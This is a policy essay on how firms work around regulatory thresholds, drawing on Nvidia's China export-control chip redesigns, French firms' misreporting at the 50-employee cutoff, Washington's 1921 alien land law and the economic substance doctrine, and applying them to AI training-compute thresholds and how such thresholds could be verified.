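In late August 2022 the U.S. government told Nvidia and its rival AMD that they would need licenses to ship certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. A general rule followed on October 7. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, which wanted to keep China from using advanced AI for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license for any chip that met two conditions at once:

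- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips.
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to at least 4,800.

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The bureau would by default refuse most applications, so a chip over both limits was in practice shut out of China.

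The rule only just covered Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models. Nvidia rated the chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its bandwidth at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the rule by reducing either number, and it chose bandwidth. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had a bandwidth of only 400 gigabytes a second. For the H800, a similar version of the newer H100, Nvidia cut the bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and left the speed score at about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

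Bandwidth between chips matters for training because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step, and slow links leave some of them idle. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less. A year later the bureau acknowledged that chips below its limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had restricted. Nvidia had lawfully and openly preserved almost all the capability that officials were trying to keep out of China.

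### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

The bureau rewrote the limits in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the bandwidth condition and kept the speed score, now called total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. For data center chips going to China, the new limits worked like this:

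| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object |

An administration official said the speed and density tests together would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Dropping the bandwidth condition would have been enough to capture both, since they scored above 4,800. The density test dealt with a different workaround, in which a buyer replaces one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer divided an H100 into four, each piece would score about 3,950, below the 4,800 cutoff. But each piece would have only a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be about 19,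 and it would need a license. Dividing the chip into ten would bring each piece below 1,600 and outside the rule, though connecting so many small chips costs money and slows them down.

Nvidia's next product for China was the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes it as part of a line that Nvidia "explicitly designed to comply with previous US curbs". Nvidia rated the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 2,368, 1.3 percent below 2,400. The chip used the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, so its density was 2.9, just under 3.2.

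The 2023 rule in effect limited single-piece data center chips to scores below 2,400, and Nvidia's H20 came almost as close to that limit as possible. A chip that scored 2,400 needed a density below 1.6 to stay outside the rule, and therefore more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, far more than a factory can print in one piece. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* says that Nvidia built the H20 to comply with the 2022 ban. The 2023 limits explain the design much better, because the 2022 limits had allowed the H800, which was nearly seven times as fast.

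The second redesign was worse for Nvidia's customers than the first. They needed almost seven H20s to do the arithmetic of one H100, which took more power and space. The rewritten rule therefore removed much of the training capability it was aimed at. But the rule no longer limited bandwidth between chips, so Nvidia restored that to 900 gigabytes a second and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

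Fast memory helps most during inference, when a model is answering users. The model produces one token at a time and has to read its active parameters from memory for each one, so the chip often spends more time reading parameters than calculating with them. Verdict reports that the H20 could not match Nvidia's best chips in training but was suitable for inference. heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* reports that Chinese companies initially rejected Nvidia's export chips, then ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models.

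Officials had written the 2023 limits around training, but by 2025 developers were getting much more out of inference. The limits were weak partly because Nvidia chose the chip's mix of features to avoid them, and partly because the way people used AI had changed, which Nvidia did not cause.

Some buyers may have trained models on H20s anyway. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes one group's claim that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had installed them in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this very likely broke a separate limit on supercomputers, which covers machines that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. If the group is right, Tencent's conduct was evasion rather than avoidance.

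### From a formula to case-by-case licenses

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two, according to the company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Officials had returned to the kind of measure they dropped in 2023. They also defined the restricted chips by comparison with the H20, which left Nvidia less room to make small changes and sell the result under another name. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

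The sums involved explain Nvidia's effort. For the quarter that ended on April 27, NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales, about a tenth of its revenue, and a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use.

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration changed course about three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments. Fortune (2025) later described the reversal as part of a trade truce with China. By July 2026 officials were also approving sales of the H200, which matches the H100's speed and has more memory. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to approve these sales faster.

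Few of the chips had arrived by then. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) gives the same account.

| Chip | Speed score | Bandwidth to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Status for sales to China |
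|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | License required from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the bandwidth limit until the 2023 rewrite |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | License required from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Below the bandwidth limit until the 2023 rewrite |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the speed and density limits until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Officials were approving licenses by July 2026 |

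The H200 is a standard product that Nvidia sells elsewhere. Case-by-case licensing weakens the motive for redesign, because a company that needs an official's approval for each sale gains little by making a chip a few percent slower. It also makes the rule much less predictable. Within fifteen months the same administration blocked a slow chip, allowed it again and began approving one nearly seven times as fast.

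### Chips bought or rented abroad

Buyers can also respond to a chip limit by changing who owns the chips or where they are. In 2023 the bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers outside China. The rewritten rule required a license for sales to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer was. On May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that this requirement applied to newer chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese firms buy those chips without licenses. It also reports that Trump officials dispute whether the gap existed. Since the 2023 rule already contained the requirement, any gap must have opened later.

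The US took longer to address renting. A company that cannot legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip can still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A commenter on the 2022 rule had pointed this out. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern, and it asked for further comments.

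The Commerce Department acted on November 16, 2026. Exporters will need a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for five additional countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

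The bureau took about a year to deal with the A800 and H800, eighteen months for the H20, and more than three years for a workaround it had heard about from the start. The new rule takes effect only after 90 days, in February 2027. In 2023 the bureau defended short notice by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

A fixed limit on chip speed also covers more chips each year as chips get faster, whereas a fixed compute threshold covers less as training methods get more efficient. An older control on computers set its limit in adjusted peak performance, and officials writing in the Federal Register (2023) expected a single processor to reach levels that would soon let companies exceed that limit without any additional technology. The 2023 rewrite exempted slower chips that manufacturers did not design or market for data centers, partly to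 stop the limits from spreading to ordinary products.

### France's 50-employee threshold

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, its new duties include setting up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan, and a works council, which represents the staff and has its own budget. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the threshold to estimate what these duties cost. They had tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and based their main estimates on manufacturers in 2000.

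Firm sizes in most countries follow a smooth curve called a power law, with many small firms and steadily fewer large ones. The French curve has a bulge just below 50 employees, drops sharply at 50, and stays lower than expected at larger sizes. Firms also seemed to stay just below the cutoff. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees reported the same number the next year, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52.

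To turn this pattern into a cost, Garicano and colleagues modeled a manager who chooses how many people to employ:

profit = α × n^θ − w × n, with up to 49 employees

profit = α × n^θ − τ × w × n − F, with 50 or more

Here n is the number of employees, w is the wage and α is the manager's ability. The exponent θ, set at 0.8, makes each extra employee add a little less output than the one before. The duties appear as τ, which raises the cost of every employee, and F, a fixed cost of crossing the threshold. A manager stops at 49 employees if that yields more profit than any size of 50 or more.

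The drop in the curve at larger sizes gives τ, and the bulge and the gap beside it help to give F. The estimate for τ was 1.023, so the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. F came out negative, at about −0.94 of one worker's yearly wage, which offsets part of that tax. The total cost on hiring the 50th employee was therefore:

50 × 0.023 − 0.94 ≈ 0.21 of a worker's yearly wage

In the model, the manager on the margin is indifferent between stopping at 49 employees and growing to about 59. At that size, the duties cost roughly €13,900 a year, less than 1 percent of payroll. If these figures are right, a modest cost is enough to make firms cluster below a cutoff.

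The cost to the whole economy was much larger, at 3.4 percent of GDP, because some productive firms stayed too small and French wages did not fall enough to prevent unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the cost would have been 1.3 percent. These results depend on assumptions such as the value of θ. Setting θ at 0.9 reduces the implied tax from 2.3 percent to 0.7 percent, and setting it at 0.5 raises the tax to 5.9 percent.

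### How much of the clustering was misreporting

Garicano and colleagues got their employee numbers from the firms' own tax returns. They doubted that lying by firms could explain much, since employers who deceived the tax or social security authorities risked heavy fines and prison.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked the tax returns against the payroll records that employers file for social security, which show when each employee started and left. The tax return asks for the average of the four quarter-end headcounts. When Askenazy and colleagues calculated the same average from the payroll records, the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

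*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of employees each firm declared with the number on its payroll from 2002 to 2015. Just below the threshold, about 50 percent of firms declared fewer employees than they had on their payroll, which suggests a lot of ordinary error. At 50 employees the share jumped to about 70 percent, which carelessness would not explain. The share of firms that left out exactly one employee jumped at 50, the share that left out two jumped at 51, and so on, each time giving a declared total of 49.

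Employers could safely underreport their headcount on tax returns because the number did not affect their tax and, in practice, they were not penalized for getting it wrong. Errors in payroll records, by contrast, could lead to heavy fines. The headcount on the tax return was often the only public figure for a firm's size, so a union looking for firms that should have a works council would have to rely on it. A firm with 55 employees that declared 49 could therefore often avoid the requirement without cutting staff. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared number passed 49.

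Misreporting could also explain evidence that seemed to show firms limiting their growth. A firm that writes 49 on the form every year will look stuck at 49. If it actually employs 55 people, it will also look unusually productive, because the tax data show 49 people producing the output of 55. Garicano and colleagues had found that firms just below the threshold were more productive than expected, and they took this as a sign that productive firms were limiting their growth.

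Their results partly withstand this criticism. They also examined payroll headcounts and still saw a drop at 50, though it was less clear, and their estimate of the labor tax depends more on the lower curve at large sizes than on the peak. But Askenazy and colleagues used the same definition of size in both sources, so their study is a better test of the peak itself. Askenazy and colleagues also followed firms over time and found signs that the threshold had only limited effects on growth and performance. Most of the apparent clustering at 49 was probably false reporting, and it is still unsettled how much real avoidance remains.

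It mattered for policy whether firms really stayed below the threshold or only reported that they did. France softened its thresholds in 2019 because the duties could discourage firms from growing, according to Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?* Askenazy and colleagues note that people had cited the high cost estimates to justify the change. Softer thresholds help firms that actually stop at 49 employees, but do little about a firm that has grown to 55 and reports fewer. Addressing that misreporting calls for comparing tax returns with payrolls.

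### Which conditions hold for training compute

Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within a precise cutoff. It could calculate from the published limits that a score of 2,368 was safe, but it had no comparable target once officials began deciding on individual sales. The American state laws set an equally precise cutoff, while Europe's is less certain.

Firms also have reason to avoid a cutoff only if crossing it would burden them more than staying under it. For Nvidia, crossing meant losing sales that reached $4.6 billion in one quarter. In California, a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations can still sell it and mostly has to write reports. Even that burden might lead to avoidance, since the French estimates suggest that firms may respond to a cost below 1 percent of payroll when avoiding it is easy. Heavier duties, like those the California governor's office has proposed,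 would make the AI case more like Nvidia's.

The main difference between compute thresholds and the chip limits is how much a company gives up to stay under them. Nvidia could cut the A100's bandwidth by a third and still have a chip nearly as good for training, but a developer that cuts training compute by a third, with the same methods, gets a worse model. The H20 is a closer parallel, because Nvidia reduced the speed that the rule counted and improved the memory and bandwidth that it didn't. A developer could similarly shift computation from training to inference, which no current threshold counts, though this is cheap only for some uses.

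The French case suggests that how firms avoid a cutoff depends partly on who can check the figure. Nvidia had to change the chip itself because anyone who bought an H20 could measure its speed, whereas French employers could just change a number on a form. Training compute is more like the French headcount, because the developer holds the records. If the duties become heavy, some companies may understate the compute used in a training run before they resort to redesigning a model.

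Economists detected misreporting by French employers because the employers had filed a second set of records for another purpose and faced fines for errors in them. Cloud companies' bills could provide a similar check on developers that rent computing power, but not on those that own their data centers.

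## What carries over from land tenure to a technical threshold

A legislature that expects people to work around a cutoff can word its rule broadly enough to leave them little room to do so. Washington State tried this with its alien land law in 1921, two years before California banned cropping contracts. Wording is one of six factors that affect how often legislators will have to amend a compute threshold. The others are how much officials can see, who wants to avoid the rule, what avoidance costs, how the rule ages, and whether the rule is just.

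### Washington's broad wording

Washington's 1889 constitution barred aliens from owning land unless they had declared in good faith that they intended to become citizens. Japanese immigrants could not become citizens, so they leased farms, mostly for five to ten years, according to Nishinoiri's *Japanese Farms in Washington* (1926).

The 1921 act, printed in the Washington State Legislature's *Session Laws, 1921*, stopped new farm leases through its definitions. "Land" included any right to its "control, possession, use, enjoyment, rents, issues or profits". "Owning" land meant having title to it or "the right to any benefit of" it. A farmer who took half the crop benefited from the land, whatever his contract called him. The act also barred aliens from serving as guardians of land and made it a crime to help anyone evade the law.

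These definitions held up in court. In *State v. O'Connell*, the state supreme court assumed that a trust gave an alien only a right to the land's income, without title, control or use, and held that this right alone broke the "very words" of the act. In California, by contrast, Okahara went free in 1923 because the wording of that state's law did not cover him.

The judges mattered too, as the Washington Supreme Court's *In re the Guardianship of Fujimoto* (1924) shows. Frank Fujimoto was born in Seattle in 1913 and had owned land in King County since 1915. His parents asked a court to appoint his father guardian of the land. The trial judge found the father fit but refused because the 1921 act disqualified him. The facts were close to those of *Yano*, and California had also banned such guardians, but the Washington court upheld its state's ban.

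The Washington court accepted that a guardian acts under a court's supervision in theory, but said that in practice the supervising court "knows very little concerning the guardian's acts" and a guardian runs the land almost as freely as an owner. It accused the California judges of "taking the purely academic view". The Washington judges could rely partly on the broad definition of "own", but they also had a separate, explicit ban on alien guardians. They were also writing seven months after the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Washington act in *Terrace v. Thompson* (1923), a ruling the California court did not have when it decided *Yano*. The judges' willingness to look at practical effects probably helped the state more than broad drafting did.

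The legislature still had to amend the act. Farmers had three months between the governor's signature and the date the act took effect, and they used the time to buy land for their American-born children, sign labor contracts and renew leases. *State v. Motomatsu* concerned a lease of almost twelve years, signed three days before the deadline. The Washington Supreme Court's 1926 ruling in the case let such leases run to their end, according to Living Snoqualmie's *Snoqualmie Valley History*. In January 1923 the state's attorney general also advised that an alien father could buy land for a native-born child if he took no interest in it himself (Seattle Times, *Alien Land Leases Illegal*, 1923), and legislators responded within weeks.

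| Year | What the Washington legislature changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | Let the state recover the value of an unlawful lease from the landlord's property; presumed that an alien's minor child held land in trust for the parent | Remedy and proof |
| 1933 | Extended to sixteen years the time in which aliens had to dispose of land they had inherited or taken for a debt | Loosening |
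| 1937 | Added noncitizens who were ineligible for citizenship to the definition of "alien"; named cropping contracts; authorized an investigator | Coverage and enforcement |

The Washington State Legislature's *Session Laws, 1923* contain the 1923 changes, and Lanza's *Some Effects of the Alien Land Act in Washington* (1934) describes the loosening. The *Session Laws, 1937* record that the governor vetoed one section that would have presumed that any alien who worked on land owned it.

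The new definition of "alien" covered Filipinos, who owed allegiance to the United States and so were not aliens in the ordinary sense. The Washington Supreme Court struck it down in *Decano v. State* (1941) because the bill's title mentioned only "aliens" and gave no notice that the text redefined the word.

Washington tightened its law twice, while California did so in 1920, 1923, 1927, 1943 and 1945. Washington's broad wording seems to have slowed the amendments and shifted their focus from what the law covered to how violations were proved, but it did not end them. Legislators there added cropping contracts by name in 1937, even though the 1921 definitions appeared to include them already. A general phrase leaves doubt until a court applies it. Seattle's prosecutor had regarded these contracts as a "stumbling block", according to the Seattle Times, until the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on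 them in November 1923.

The compute laws have broad phrases too, such as Europe's "cumulative" compute and California's "other material modifications", which should make repeated amendments against avoidance less likely. The nearest equivalent to "any benefit" would be to count every operation that contributed to a model, including the training of its teacher model, but that would cover models small enough to run on a phone as well as dangerous ones. Broad wording also does nothing about drift, because the capability that 10^26 operations can produce changes from year to year however the law defines compute.

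### A general rule against avoidance

California's clause on transfers "colorable in form" covered only interests in land. American tax law has a more general anti-avoidance rule, the economic substance doctrine. Detailed tax rules let people predict what they owe, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains, but courts developed doctrines to deny a tax benefit even when a transaction met the literal terms of the rules. Congress put this one into the tax code through the Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must pass two tests:

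- It changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for it, apart from that tax effect.

A taxpayer who fails either test pays a penalty of 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction, according to Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022). Liability is strict, so the government does not have to prove bad intent.

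A recent case shows how such a rule can work after a patch fails. Two parts of the 2017 tax law took effect at different times, and in 2018 the telecommunications group Liberty Global used the gap to shield a large gain from tax. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the Treasury had issued a regulation to close the gap. A court struck it down because the Treasury had skipped public comment. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine and won. In April 2026 an appeals court upheld the decision, denying the company a refund that Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) puts at $110 million.

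The economic substance doctrine creates uncertainty because Congress did not spell out when it is "relevant". Taxpayers and officials have struggled with the question since 2010, according to Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine*. In November 2025 the Tax Court required a separate finding of relevance. Five months later, the Tenth Circuit found the doctrine relevant because Liberty Global had sought a benefit that Congress did not intend. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Eid objected in *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026) that this approach relies too much on courts and the government to make the law clear to taxpayers. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) sides with the majority and calls the company's steps "farcical".

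A compute law could tell regulators to disregard any arrangement with no substantial purpose except to keep a model below the threshold. Regulators could then probably disregard the splitting of a training run between two affiliates, because the split serves no other purpose. They would usually have to accept distillation and reinforcement learning, which produce cheaper or better models. If a developer trains for a shorter time, there is no sham arrangement to disregard, and regulators would have little basis for counting operations that never took place.

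Liberty Global had also conceded that three of its four steps had no substantial purpose apart from tax. Few AI developers would concede that a training method had no substantial purpose apart from avoiding a threshold. A general anti-avoidance clause would therefore spare legislators some amendments aimed at arrangements that exist only on paper, but not many other amendments. It would also weaken one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is that a developer can tell before training whether the law applies.

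### What officials can check

Land deals left written records, such as deeds, leases and cropping contracts, that judges could read. Oregon's *1923 Alien Exclusion Law* required trustees for ineligible aliens and their children to file a verified report every year. In Washington, it was a crime for an alien to refuse to tell a prosecutor what interest he had in land, although Lanza points out that he did not have to volunteer the information.

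Paperwork could still hide who benefited from the land. A farmer named Katsuno gave an American $5,000 toward land in the White River valley, south of Seattle, with no written evidence of the trust. He then subscribed for 1,997 of the 2,000 shares in the company that took over the land, as the Washington Supreme Court (1926) recounts. Katsuno later gave his shares to his ten-year-old daughter. According to Nishinoiri, the trial judge found that he reported to her guardian only orally and ran the farm as he wished. But neighbors could see who was farming, and a prosecutor could call them as witnesses.

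The size of a training run, unlike the use of farmland, is not visible to outsiders. The compute laws rely on figures that developers report, and Ansari assesses which technical methods could check them.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer used and for how long | Omits developers' own data centers and does not add up work across cloud companies | Usable now |
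| Software that recognizes AI training | Identified training with 95 percent accuracy in tests | Nobody has systematically tested it on disguised work | Usable now with cooperative companies |
| Power monitoring | That a site is doing very large computations | Cannot distinguish training from, say, climate modeling | Usable now for rough detection |
| Physical inspection | What equipment a site has | Labor-intensive and not continuous | Usable now |
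| Metering on the chip | The number of operations performed | No working prototype secure enough for regulators | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread |
| Replaying saved stages of training | That the declared run produced the model | Methods are still at an early stage | Needs research |

Nvidia's H100 has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. For now, billing records and inspections are the best evidence available, and a regulator needs legal authority to demand them.

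Finding a hidden training run would be harder than checking a declared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how officials could enforce an international agreement on AI, reports that Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips but had identified the buildings that housed only 15 percent of them. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s.

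At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take more than seven months to perform 10^26 operations but only 23 days to perform 10^25. A lower threshold would therefore be easier to cross in a building that satellites might miss. Knowing where a data center is also isn't enough to tell whether a training run there crossed the threshold, because the same chips can train a model one month and answer users' questions the next.

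Legislators who can't see how developers avoid a compute threshold are less likely to amend it repeatedly, as California did with its land laws, but only because they can't forbid arrangements they don't know about. Governor Stephens could list the methods farmers were using and count their acres. A regulator who has only the totals developers report could do neither. Legislators are more likely to amend the rules on records and inspection, as Washington State did when it authorized an investigator in 1937.

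### Who wants to avoid the rule

Washington had 699 Japanese farms in 1920 and California had thousands. All of these farmers needed a way to keep working, and once a court had approved a contract, anyone could copy it. Landowners were also willing to deal with them. Nishinoiri writes that those in Washington preferred Japanese tenants because they paid high rents and took good care of the property. Washington's 1923 amendment on the value of leases targeted these landlords.

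A threshold of 10^26 operations concerns far fewer parties than the land laws did. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier. A group that small will try fewer ways of avoiding the rule than thousands of farmers did, and officials can watch each company.

The companies can also help write the law, an option the farmers lacked. As immigrants who could not become citizens, the farmers could not vote, so they had to rearrange their affairs or sue. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law, and Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. A company that can help write a threshold has less need to stay below it, though it may press for one that suits its business.

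AI developers have partners comparable to the landlords. Cloud companies rent out chips, and other developers publish weights that anyone can build on. The 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but Ansari notes that a customer can divide work among several providers.

A long series of amendments is less likely for now because there are few developers. If better methods let hundreds of companies train dangerous models, the regulator will be in a position more like California's in 1920.

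### What avoidance costs

Changing the label on a contract could keep a farmer on the land, but in Washington farmers soon had to give up more to stay. Nishinoiri followed 51 farmers in the White River valley whose leases ran out between 1921 and 1923. Twenty-three stayed on the same farm as wage laborers, and others left. In the Densho archive's *Kara Kondo Interview* (2002), Kondo recalls that her family had to leave its 160 acres soon after the law passed and moved in with an uncle.

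The acreage worked by Japanese farmers in Washington fell 72 percent, from 25,340 acres in 1920 to 7,030 in 1925. In California it fell by about a third from 1919 to 1925. Washington's definitions may have caused some of the difference, because a farmer who gave up every benefit from the land had little left to keep. Japanese farmers in Washington also leased nearly all their land, so they had more to lose when leases ended.

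For an AI developer, the price of training less depends on how far above the threshold it would otherwise go. By Ho and colleagues' equation, with their average k of 0.168, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 operations loses:

0.168 × ln(1.2 / 0.9) ≈ 0.048 units

Frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, so the developer falls about a month behind. If the developer had planned a run of 3 × 10^26, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.2 units, or more than four months. When k is estimated separately for each model family, the smaller loss ranges from three to six weeks.

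Cutting a training run short therefore makes sense only when the run would otherwise end slightly above the threshold, so legislators have little reason to amend the law to prevent it. They are more likely to need amendments against methods that sacrifice less capability, such as dividing a run between affiliates, especially if the law's duties become heavier.

### How the rules age

Washington's law covered more land each year without amendment because Japanese farmers could not lawfully renew their leases when they expired. At the start of 1923, they leased 93 percent of the 13,635 acres they worked. Nishinoiri calculated from the expiry dates that they would have only about 930 acres after 1931, all of it in the names of their American-born children. Advances in farming, such as better tractors or seeds, could not change what counted as a lease.

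As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, perhaps ten times less after 15 months, so models with that capability can fall below a fixed threshold. The largest developers are also using more compute, which brings more models above the threshold. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months.

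The land law also aged, though because of changes in population and citizenship law rather than technology. Washington's 1921 definition of "alien" left out Filipino farmers, and the legislature tried to add them sixteen years later. Compute thresholds will probably need updating much sooner. Of the six factors, aging gives the strongest reason to expect repeated amendments to compute laws, even if no developer ever tried to avoid one. But these amendments would change a number or a measure, whereas California's amendments banned particular arrangements.

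### A racist exclusion and a safety rule

Calling a farmer's contract a "loophole" takes the legislature's side. The farmers were protecting their families from a law that should never have existed, and every gap in it did some good. Jean Stefancic's article on *Terrace*, as summarized by the Legal History Blog (2014), describes the alien land laws as neutral on their face but meant to keep nonwhite foreigners out of farming. A dairy farmer near Kent, Washington, whose lease was about to expire, told Nishinoiri that the law was "inhuman, merciless and unjust". He did not know how he would earn a living after the next year.

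If a safety law works, people who might be harmed by a cyberattack or a biological weapon have a fair claim to see its gaps closed. White farmers who disliked competition had no comparable claim against their Japanese neighbors. Another difference is that an AI developer can comply with SB 53 and still sell its model, whereas a Japanese farmer could not comply with the land law and keep running his own farm.

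Critics dispute whether compute laws do much for safety. Hooker thinks training compute is a poor guide to risk, and Sacks thinks a low threshold would burden startups. If they are right about a particular model, a developer who stays below the threshold may not have endangered anyone. A compute law that covers large models but not smaller, more efficient ones has a loophole only if the smaller ones pose a serious risk.

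The land cases also show a risk of broad powers to stop avoidance, since reading a law by its purpose does good only if the purpose is good. The judges in *Fujimoto* preferred "common sense" to "technical legal adroitness" and wrote of "fecund aliens" whose American-born children threatened to nullify the law. Their approach kept a father from managing his ten-year-old son's land, while the more technical reasoning in *Yano* had protected a child.

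Amendments that close loopholes are easier to defend in court when the law has a legitimate purpose, and companies that accept that purpose have less reason to exploit the loopholes. Disagreement over the law's merits makes it harder to predict whether legislators will tighten or loosen it. Washington kept its land law until the legislature repealed it in the *Session Laws, 1967*. The US executive order that contained the first general compute threshold lasted fifteen months before a new president revoked it.
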